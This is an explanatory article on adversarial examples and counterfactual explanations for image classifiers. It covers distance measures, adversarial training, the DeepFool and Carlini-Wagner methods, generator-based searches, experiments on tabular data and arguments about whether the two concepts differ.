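# Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

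## Image classifiers and the two kinds of flipping change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings, often tens of millions of numbers, come from training on labelled pictures. A person can learn almost nothing from those numbers about why a given picture received its label, so researchers often alter the picture instead until the label changes. Any alteration that makes the classifier output a different label is a flipping change.

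Two kinds of alteration can make a classifier change its label for a photograph of a cat from "cat" to "dog". The first adjusts the pixels by amounts too small to notice, so people still see the same cat. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, which is an altered input, close to the original, that the classifier gets wrong by human judgement. The second changes the mouth, the eyes and the set of the ears until the animal looks like a dog. The result can serve as a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered input that is close to the original, receives a different label, and helps a person understand the original prediction.

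Only the dog-like picture seems to explain anything. It suggests that ears and mouths matter to this classifier. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which describes a system for finding such features automatically, lists mouth, eye shape and ears among the strongest for one real cat-and-dog classifier. The picture's closeness to the original also matters, because a photograph of an unrelated dog would get the label "dog" too, but would differ from the cat in every respect and so wouldn't show which features changed the label.

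Calling a classifier's answer "wrong" in the definition of an adversarial example presupposes a true label, the class that competent people would assign. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) stress that adversarial examples are mistakes by definition and need not be invisible. They perturbed images of cats towards "dog" (and dogs towards "cat") enough for people to notice, but not enough to change what an unhurried viewer would call the animal. When they flashed the images for about 63 milliseconds, the perturbations influenced people's answers too. They follow a common convention in giving the altered image the clean image's label, on the assumption that a small change cannot turn a cat into something else. If the altered cat looks like a dog, that assumption fails, and "dog" is no longer clearly a mistake.

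### Pixels, scores and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image as a vector with one brightness value per pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, and a colour image with three values per pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 values and is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called pixel space.

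The network uses this vector to compute one score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the surface in pixel space where their scores tie. A flipping change moves an image from one side of a boundary to the other.

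One way to find such a move is to follow the input gradient, which lists, for each of the 150,528 pixel values, how much the "dog" score would rise if that value went up slightly. The gradient points in the direction in pixel space that raises the score fastest. Backpropagation, the same calculation used to adjust a network's settings during training, computes it in one pass. Most search methods take a small step along the gradient, recompute it, and repeat until the label flips.

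### The size of a change

"Close to the original" needs a measure of distance, and the usual ones come from a family called lp norms. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the values. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, however many others change.

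A greyscale image of three pixels is enough to show that these measures can disagree. Suppose the original is (0.2, 0.5, 0.6).

| Altered image | Change | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.6) | one pixel by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.7, 0.8) | all three by 0.2 | 0.6 | about 0.35 | 0.2 |

The image with one altered pixel is closer to the original in l1 distance, but the image with three altered pixels is closer in l2 and l-infinity distance. An lp distance favours a few large changes when p is small and many small changes when p is large.

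The gap between the l-infinity and l1 distances is much larger in a full-sized image. If each of 150,528 values shifts by 4/255, which is under two per cent of the brightness range, the l-infinity distance is 4/255 but the l1 distance is about 2,361. Turning a black patch of 28 by 28 pixels white produces roughly the same l1 distance. Carlini and Wagner warn that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

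Researchers usually set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the changed one. An l-infinity budget of 0.25 allows the table's second image but not its first.

### Training against the worst case

The obvious remedy for adversarial examples is to put them into the training set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this early on and lowered a network's error on handwritten digits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

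min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its true label, δ a change within the budget ε, and θ the network's settings. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the true label less probability, and E is the average over the data. The goal is to find the settings that make the average loss smallest when every image has undergone the worst change the budget allows.

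Training alternates between the two problems. The usual method for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, which moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the budget, and repeats. For the outer minimum, the training procedure adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images, then starts a new search against the adjusted network. Training takes a lot of computation because every adjustment needs its own round of attacks.

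The inner search is not guaranteed to find the true worst case, but Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that it comes close. For each of several images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The formula also keeps the label y for every altered image, which is reasonable only if the budget is too small to turn an image of a cat into one of a dog.

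Such training produces a robust classifier, which keeps its prediction under most changes within a stated budget. An ordinary classifier is trained without any robustness procedure. The standard measure is robust accuracy, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so evaluators attack the classifier and count the images it still labels correctly. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack makes it mislabel 20 of those, robust accuracy is at most 60 per cent, and a stronger attack might lower that upper bound. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

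Robust classifiers have improved considerably by this measure. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent accuracy against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of about 75 per cent at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a network with 79.7 per cent accuracy on clean images and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255. Robust ImageNet networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of matching design, by an average of 8.5 percentage points according to Bunzel.

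A classifier that is stable within a budget also does not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues made images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, then tested 17 other robust classifiers on them. These classifiers matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent agreement between people. However, robust training changes the input gradient in ways people can see, and much work on counterfactual images builds on this.

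### Realistic images and the models that make them

Most points in pixel space don't look like pictures of anything. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) propose a thought experiment in which someone draws every pixel value at random, over and over, until a person accepts the result as a natural image. In practice, this never happens. Yet brightening a real photograph or bending it slightly produces another realistic image nearby. Realistic images therefore seem to fill a thin, connected region, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

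How literally to take the manifold hypothesis is debatable. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls it controversial but cites experiments on many image datasets that support it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite estimates that images vary in orders of magnitude fewer independent directions than they have pixels. A loose version of the hypothesis is enough to distinguish the two altered cats. Faint, structured noise plausibly pushes the photograph slightly off the manifold, whereas redrawing the ears moves it along the manifold towards the dogs.

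A generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data, approximates the manifold, which nobody can specify exactly. Three types of generative model are common in this field.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. It is trained to rebuild images accurately while keeping the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. Decoding a new code drawn from that distribution gives a new image.

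A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones. BigGAN, the generator that Reznik and colleagues used, makes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 values, from 128 random numbers and a chosen class.

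A diffusion model is trained on real images corrupted with varying amounts of random noise, and it learns to estimate the original images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues link the better images from diffusion models and some GANs to these models' ability to fit a thin region, which variational autoencoders tend to fit poorly.

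A search for a flipping change can use a generative model as a prior to keep the altered image close to the data manifold. The result usually looks far better, but it depends on the generator as well as the classifier under study. A convincing dog's ear may therefore reflect what the generator learned from images of dogs more than anything the classifier relies on.

### Where the two ideas come from

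The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They expected a good network to ignore tiny disturbances, which don't change what a picture shows. But they made AlexNet, then a leading classifier, label a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich" by searching for the smallest change to each that would produce that label. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a standard image file.

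Random noise does much less damage than changes designed to fool a classifier. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51 per cent of them correctly classified, while far smaller designed changes left none. Examples built against one digit classifier also fooled others, with error rates from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair of classifiers.

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning from law and philosophy. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that someone whose loan application an algorithm had rejected could use without understanding the algorithm. In their example, the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered one if the income had been £45,000. Such a statement should help the applicant understand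 the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. It describes how the decision depends on external facts, such as income, but not how the algorithm works internally.

Counterfactual explanations draw on an account of "if" sentences that the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in 1968 and 1973. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) summarises the account this way: "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. For Lewis, close worlds keep the laws of nature and avoid widespread violations of them, while differences in particular facts have little effect on closeness. He conceded that this notion of similarity remained the weak point of his theory.

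Wachter and colleagues represented a world as a list of input values and measured similarity between worlds with a distance function. Their version kept the theory's weakness, which is that the closest world depends on how similarity is measured. For a loan, the inputs are quantities people already understand, and a small change in income is meaningful under most reasonable measures. For an image, the inputs are pixels, and the closest world in which the classifier outputs "dog" may be the original photograph with the invisible noise added. Wachter and colleagues recognized that an altered image must come from a "possible world" as well as be close to the original, and they thought counterfactuals could not yet serve reliably as explanations for natural images.

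Current methods still have this difficulty. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the search for a visual counterfactual can become an adversarial attack. In the face-image tests of *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), two explanation methods built on diffusion models, DiME and ACE, flipped most predictions through low-contrast changes. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) use the term "the explanatory divide" for the contrast between using the same computation to produce adversarial examples and using it to produce counterfactual explanations. This raises the question of when a minimal change that flips a prediction also explains it.

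## The optimisation problem behind both

A search for a flipping change has two aims that pull against each other. The altered input should stay close to the original, but the classifier should give it a different label. Researchers who study adversarial examples and researchers who study counterfactual explanations both turn these aims into a sum and look for the input that makes it smallest. In slightly simplified symbols, Freiesleben writes the problem as:

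min over x′ of d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), t)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and d(x, x′) is the distance between them. In the second term, f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered input, t is the target output, and d′ measures how far f(x′) is from t. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts relative to changing the input. Minimising the sum leaves the image almost unchanged if λ is tiny, but allows a big change to reach the target if λ is large.

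Training adjusts the classifier's settings, but this search keeps them fixed and adjusts the picture instead. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser capable of training the classifier seemed to find counterfactuals equally well.

### Filling in the terms

Wachter and colleagues used the squared difference between output and target as the second term, and raised λ in steps until the output was close enough to the target. They suggested a weighted l1 norm for the distance. It divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then sums the results. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. The l1 norm also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to describe.

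Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With a plain squared distance, the search lowered the grade average to an impossible −1.6 and barely changed the exam score. When they changed only the distance, to the weighted l1 distance, the search left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

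Most versions of the problem also restrict which inputs are valid. In the law school data, race takes only the values 0 and 1, but the unrestricted search produced values such as 0.3. Wachter and colleagues therefore fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the solution closer to the original input. For images, every pixel value must usually stay between 0 and 1.

### Constraints and budgets

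A second way to write the problem turns the label into a hard condition:

min over x′ of d(x, x′), such that the label of x′ differs from the label of x

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula with the l2 distance to define an adversarial perturbation. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses it with the same distance to define a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues had already noticed the overlap, calling DeepFool's perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", provided the distance function is the right one. A targeted version of the formula requires one particular label, such as "dog", instead of any new label.

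The hard condition is difficult to optimise because the label changes in jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a smoother function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier predicts the target class. Adding this function to the distance, with a weight, gives a weighted sum again. For a suitable weight, the sum has the same best solution as the constrained form.

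A third form fixes the distance in advance. The search may go anywhere within a perturbation budget ε and tries to bring the output as close to the target as it can:

min over x′ of d′(f(x′), t), such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The inner step of adversarial training solves a closely related problem, in which the search pushes the output away from the true label. The simplest solver is the fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, depending on which direction pushes the output further from the true label. Projected gradient descent, the usual choice in adversarial training, takes several smaller steps instead. Neither method is designed to find the smallest change that flips the prediction, so their attacks may go well past the decision boundary.

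Counterfactual research has mostly stayed with the weighted sum. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) presents it as the problem that such methods typically solve in some version. Some methods use genetic algorithms to pursue the aims side by side, according to *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), but following the gradient of a weighted sum is more common. Later work has added terms to the sum, such as a penalty on the number of changed features or on the distance to the nearest real data point. Most solvers are heuristics, as *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) points out. They find an input with the required label but can't guarantee that it is the closest.

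### How DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search

DeepFool starts from the case where the problem has an exact answer. Suppose a classifier has two classes and one score, f(x) = w·x + b, and picks the class by the sign of the score. The vector w holds one weight per input value, and w·x multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. The decision boundary is then flat, and the shortest way to it is perpendicular:

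r = −f(x) · w / |w|²

Here r is the change to the input and |w| is the l2 length of w. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, with the input gradient in place of w. It steps to where the boundary would be if this approximation were exact, then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps often end on the boundary, the method multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it. With more than two classes, each step moves toward the class whose approximate boundary is nearest.

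DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but it finds very small ones. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report an average perturbation of 0.19 per cent of the image's l2 length, compared with 4.7 per cent for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison slightly favours DeepFool, since the sign method is designed for speed and a small l-infinity distance. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, compared with 80 for the sign method.

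The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the weighted sum directly, and its strength depends largely on the choice of the second term. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates. One of the best takes the highest score among the other classes, subtracts the target's score, and counts any negative result as zero. Once the target class leads, this term vanishes and only the distance matters. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which most earlier attacks had used. It led to image changes up to about three times as large as the best candidates did. The target's probability hardly responds to small changes near the original image but responds strongly near the boundary, so a weight large enough to start the search is far too large later, when the cross-entropy term outweighs the distance term.

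Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest weight, c, that still produces the target label. They use 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round when comparing the candidates. They also restart the search from several random points near the image, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues also use random restarts, but they suggest presenting several local minima as a diverse set of counterfactuals, since a loan applicant may be able to act on one and not on another.

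### A linear case by hand

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) made the first detailed mathematical comparison of these methods in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They assumed that the score is linear near the input, used the l2 distance for every method, and solved each problem exactly.

For an input with two values, let w = (3, 4), so that |w|² = 25, and let the current score be −5. The target score is 0, which is the decision boundary. DeepFool's formula gives a change of 5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8). The first value adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the score and the second adds 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, which raises the score by 5 to 0. The change has length 1, and no shorter change reaches the boundary.

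For Wachter's method, Pawelczyk and colleagues attach λ to the distance instead of the target term. The method then has to find the change δ that minimises

(w·δ − m)² + λ|δ|²

where m is the target score minus the current score, here 5. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best δ points along w and equals

δ = m · w / (λ + |w|²)

The only difference from DeepFool's formula, when the target is 0, is the extra λ in the denominator. It makes the step too short:

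| λ | Change δ | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | (0.3, 0.4) | −2.5 |
| 1 | (0.577, 0.769) | −0.192 |
| 0.1 | (0.598, 0.797) | −0.020 |
| towards 0 | towards (0.6, 0.8) | towards 0 |

After the step, the score still falls short of the target by mλ / (λ + |w|²), which is above zero for every positive λ. Wachter's method therefore reaches the target exactly, and coincides with DeepFool, only in the limit as λ goes to 0. A user can stop at a small λ or set the target slightly beyond the boundary. For example, with a target of 1 and λ = 1, the new score is about 0.77 and the label flips.

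A preprint of the same paper instead gave the best value as λ = |w|² / (|w|² − 1), which is 25/24 in the example. Put into the correct formula, that value leaves the score at −0.2, so the label does not change. The preprint's proof dropped a factor of 1/λ when simplifying a matrix inverse, which led to a step of mλw / (λ + |w|²). With λ = 25/24, this incorrect expression does equal (0.6, 0.8), which may be why the error was easy to miss. The published proof restores the factor and gives the limit λ → 0, but the published text still describes raising λ until the score meets the target. That is right for Wachter's original formula, where λ multiplies the target term, but here λ multiplies the distance, so it has to shrink.

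The Carlini-Wagner attack reaches the same point with a different penalty. If the two classes have scores f and −f, the target class starts 10 behind, and the attack adds c times the remaining deficit to the squared distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the solution δ = c·w. A weight of c = 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.4), which falls short of the boundary, and c = m/|w|² = 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.8), which reaches it. Their formula holds only up to c = 0.2. For any larger c, the exact solution stays at (0.6, 0.8), because the deficit is zero there and moving further would only add distance. The attack can therefore reach the boundary with a finite weight, whereas a squared penalty only approaches it.

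### How far the gradient result reaches

The agreement depends on the shared l2 distance. Wachter and colleagues had proposed a weighted l1 distance. If both features in the example vary equally in the data, the smallest change by that measure is (0, 1.25), which alters only the feature with the larger weight. An l-infinity version of DeepFool would return about (0.71, 0.71). Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their formulas can account for the scaling by each feature's variation, but replacing l1 with l2 is a bigger alteration because it loses the sparse answers that Wachter and colleagues wanted. The results can also differ if a feature isn't allowed to change. If the first feature were a person's age, a counterfactual method that held it fixed would return (0, 1.25) even with the l2 distance.

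For a neural network, the linear formula only approximates the model near one input. DeepFool updates its approximation at every step, while the other two methods follow gradients on a curved surface and may reach different local minima. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore expect the outputs to be most similar when the input starts near the boundary, where a small change is enough to cross it.

They also derived upper bounds on the distance between the outputs of different methods, and no distance in their experiments exceeded its bound. This is weak evidence of similarity because the bounds can be very loose. In the example with λ = 1, the outputs of Wachter's method and DeepFool are about 0.04 apart, but the l2 bound is 24. As λ shrinks, the outputs converge while the bound grows without limit. The case for equivalence comes from the exact solutions, which establish it conclusively in the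 linear setting.

### The same search inside a generator

Some methods of both kinds search for a change in a generative model's latent code instead of in the input. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) wanted adversarial examples that look like real data, and thought these would also reveal more about the classifier than noise does. They trained a GAN and, separately, an inverter, a network that finds the latent code for an image. Their attack looks for the code closest to the original image's code from which the GAN generates an image that the classifier labels differently.

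The simpler of their two search procedures draws thousands of random codes close to the original, turns each into an image, and runs the classifier on it. If no label changes, it widens the range slightly and repeats. Once some images change the label, it keeps the one whose code is nearest to the original. The other procedure starts with a wide range and narrows it, which is about four times as fast. Neither needs the classifier's gradients, so the attack also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests.

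The attack finds changes that people can describe. On handwritten digits, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, a small neural network, predict 3. In photographs of churches and towers, the attack changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening a roof, narrowing a building or replacing a tree with a tower. Zhao and colleagues present these pictures as adversarial examples, although "tower" may be the correct label for a photograph that has gained one. The church and tower classifier was also easy to fool, since it was only 71.3 per cent accurate before the attack.

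C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method from *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019), performs nearly the same search for records such as loan applications. It searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder and can hold protected features such as age or sex fixed. It measures distance between codes, so nobody has to decide how many pounds of income equal one year of employment.

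Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two objectives are identical under two conditions: both methods use the same generator and inverter, and no feature is protected. Each method then solves

min over δ of |δ|, such that h(G(E(x) + δ)) ≠ h(x)

where E turns the input into a code, G turns a code back into an input, and h is the predicted label. The proof consists of a substitution. C-CHVAE looks for the smallest shift δ, while the natural adversarial example attack looks for the nearest new code, and the new code is simply the old one plus δ. Unlike the gradient results, this one doesn't need a linear classifier.

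The two methods can produce different outputs even with an identical objective, because both sample at random and may stop at different radii. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the distance between the outputs is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the two searches succeed. L is the generator's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can move when the code moves by a given amount. If L is 2 and the searches stop at radii of 0.5 and 0.6, the outputs are at most 2.2 apart. The bound only ensures that both outputs are near the starting point, and they could still lie on opposite sides of it. The paper's estimate of L also grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it would be of little use for a deep image generator.

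The conditions for equivalence leave out much of what distinguishes the methods in practice. As originally published, one uses a GAN and the other a variational autoencoder, and the two may have learned different distributions of realistic inputs. A counterfactual's usefulness to an applicant also depends largely on protected features. The equivalence therefore covers the search with a given generator, but not the generator itself, which can introduce its own failures when the inputs are images.

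### Tests on income, bail and credit records

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the methods on three datasets about people. Adult has 48,842 entries, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants, and the outcome is whether they were released on bail. German Credit has 1,000 loan applications. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. They then used every method to try to flip unfavourable predictions to favourable ones.

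The match rate between a counterfactual method and an attack is the share of people for whom the two return nearly the same record. Two records count as nearly the same if their l2 distance, divided by the square root of the number of features, is below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. With 25 features, two records that differ by 0.1 in a single feature are 0.02 apart on this measure. Wachter's method matched DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack well even at strict thresholds, and C-CHVAE matched the natural adversarial example attack better than the gradient-based ones.

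A second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares how two methods rank the features by how much each method changes them. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the averages. The last column covers the pairs with one gradient-based method and one that uses a generator.

| Data and classifier | Wachter's method and Carlini-Wagner | Wachter's method and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples | Mixed pairs |
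|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

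Correlations between methods in the same family range from about 0.90 to 1.00, with one exception at 0.88, while those between methods from different families range from 0.44 to 0.86. A method's search procedure therefore predicts its output better than its intended purpose (attack or explanation) does. The pattern is weakest for logistic regression on Adult, where methods from different families also correlate at 0.80 or more.

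Some of the agreement comes from the set-up. Every method used the l2 distance and could change every feature, including ones that a real applicant could not. C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial example attack shared a single variational autoencoder, so their near-perfect correlations are mostly what one would expect from two random searches for the same thing. Logistic regression has a linear score, so all three gradient-based methods should move straight along w and rank the features identically. Their measured agreement is lower than that, probably because of implementation details such as restricting values to between 0 and 1 or stopping the optimiser early.

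None of these experiments used images. On images, two methods could agree closely on thousands of pixel changes that nobody can interpret. The algebra still applies to image classifiers wherever their scores are close to linear, but the measured correlations may not hold for them.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation if the algorithms return the same thing. Comparing outputs more precisely wouldn't help, because the same output can serve both purposes. If the two features in the worked example were income and savings, an honest applicant could work towards the change (0.6, 0.8), while a dishonest one could falsely report it. Browne and Swift call the two procedures "formally equivalent" and look for the difference in what the altered features mean to people.

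## Arguments over whether they are the same thing

Most definitions of an adversarial example depend on the image's true label, but the search for a change that flips the classifier's answer does not use that label. Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that attack and explanation methods return the same outputs therefore does not show that attacks and explanations are the same thing. Researchers who think the two differ have attributed the difference to the distance measure, the realism of the altered image, the meaning of the altered features, the user's purpose, or whether the classifier's new answer is correct.

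### Distance and possible worlds

The argument that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same thing rests on a point Wachter and colleagues made about DeepFool. They argued that, with the right distance function, the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer leads to the closest possible world in which that answer is different. They still thought that existing adversarial examples made poor explanations.

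Standard adversarial attacks mostly use distance measures that favour small changes to many variables, whereas people find changes to a few variables easier to interpret. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't show a possible world.

Browne and Swift reject both grounds. They answer the first with an attack that changes a single, clearly visible pixel, which is the sparsest possible change but explains nothing. They answer the second by noting that adversarial images are not impossible, since people have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras, and fooled classifiers with the photographs.

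One-pixel attacks show that sparsity isn't enough to make a change an explanation, but they don't show that every distance measure must fail to separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, accept the objection about possible worlds but argue that a distance built from the features of robust classifiers can separate them. Freiesleben is more doubtful, because an adversarial image can look almost identical to the original, so a distance that matched human judgement should rate it as close too.

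The printed photographs are a good reply if "possible" means "able to exist". But Wachter and colleagues may have wanted the image to resemble those that occur naturally, and Browne and Swift concede that such specific noise is unlikely to arise by chance.

In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) turn this second reading into a definition. They define both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as altered images that lie within a set distance of the original and for which the classifier ranks the target class highest. The two differ only in how probable the image is under the distribution that real images come from. A counterfactual explanation must reach a set probability threshold, which an adversarial example must not exceed. The true distribution is unknown, so they use a generative model's estimate. They propose checking an image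 by how many bits it would take to compress with that model. A realistic alteration should need about as many bits as the original, and an adversarial one many more.

This test is usable, but it ignores the true label. A realistic picture of a cat that the classifier labels a dog counts as a counterfactual explanation, even when the mistake is obvious. The result also depends on the generative model and the threshold, so the same altered image can be an adversarial example under one generative model and a counterfactual explanation under another.

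### The meaning of what changes

Browne and Swift argue that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ in semantics, by which they mean the relation between a sign and what it stands for. The same mathematics applies to a list of pixel values and a list of personal details. But an explanation has to use terms that its audience understands, such as income, grade average or body mass index, and the redness of one pixel is not such a term.

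The features can be bad reasons for the decision. A counterfactual showing that race or gender decided a job application still explains the decision, even if it only gives grounds for disregarding the result. For images, Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaningful features inside the network. In an example they call contrived, a picture is labelled "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation were 0.87, the label would be "car". Such an explanation requires neurons that respond reliably to one nameable thing, but they cite a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

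Freiesleben answers with the example of a loan applicant who gets a loan by falsely claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but changing it tricks the system, so a change to meaningful features can still be an attack. Conversely, some methods seem to produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without first finding any higher-level concepts in the network.

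Freiesleben also argues from research practice that if adversarial examples and counterfactuals differed only in the meaning of the features, anyone attacking a system with a few meaningful inputs would borrow a counterfactual method. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) instead introduces a new attack that concentrates on features experts consider irrelevant to the decision. This is weak evidence, because researchers often develop separate tools for the same job, and Pawelczyk and colleagues found that methods from the two fields coincide on tabular data.

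Browne and Swift's proposal works better if the meaning belongs to the change as a whole. A redrawn ear consists of thousands of new pixel values that mean nothing individually, but people see an ear. With this amendment, the proposal provides a way to tell when a person can make sense of a change that flips the classifier's answer, but not when the new answer is wrong, as the pet example shows.

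### Purpose and presentation

Some researchers think the two differ in purpose. A 2020 survey by Verma and colleagues, which Freiesleben discusses, keeps the terms apart because attackers want changes that nobody notices, while explainers want changes that are few, realistic and feasible. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions with Counterfactual Explanations* (Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) contrasts flipping a decision with explaining it. According to Freiesleben, the paper adds that a counterfactual informs people about the changes, while an adversarial example hides them.

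This argument depends on the premise that a thing's purpose is part of what it is. Freiesleben rejects that premise here, arguing that a definition should be objective and independent of anyone's intentions. The purposes also overlap. An attacker may prefer a realistic image because it attracts less notice, someone may study counterfactuals to learn how to cheat a system, and engineers use both to improve a model. Freiesleben calls Grath and colleagues' contrast a solid observation about presentation, but says the underlying object is the same.

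Requiring independence from intentions is too strict for a word like "explanation", which plausibly names something by its function, as "disguise" and "warning" do. But the crossover cases show that the images themselves cannot be sorted by purpose. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) accordingly lists adversarial perturbations as a form of contrastive explanation and says that they can count as counterfactuals.

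### Misclassification and closeness

Freiesleben's own proposal separates the altered input from its presentation to a person. Given a classifier f, an original input x and a distance d, the definitions build on one another:

- An *alternative* is any input x′ that gets a different label, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An *ε-alternative* is an alternative within the budget, so that d(x, x′) < ε.
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
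- An *adversarial* is an ε-alternative whose label differs from its true label.
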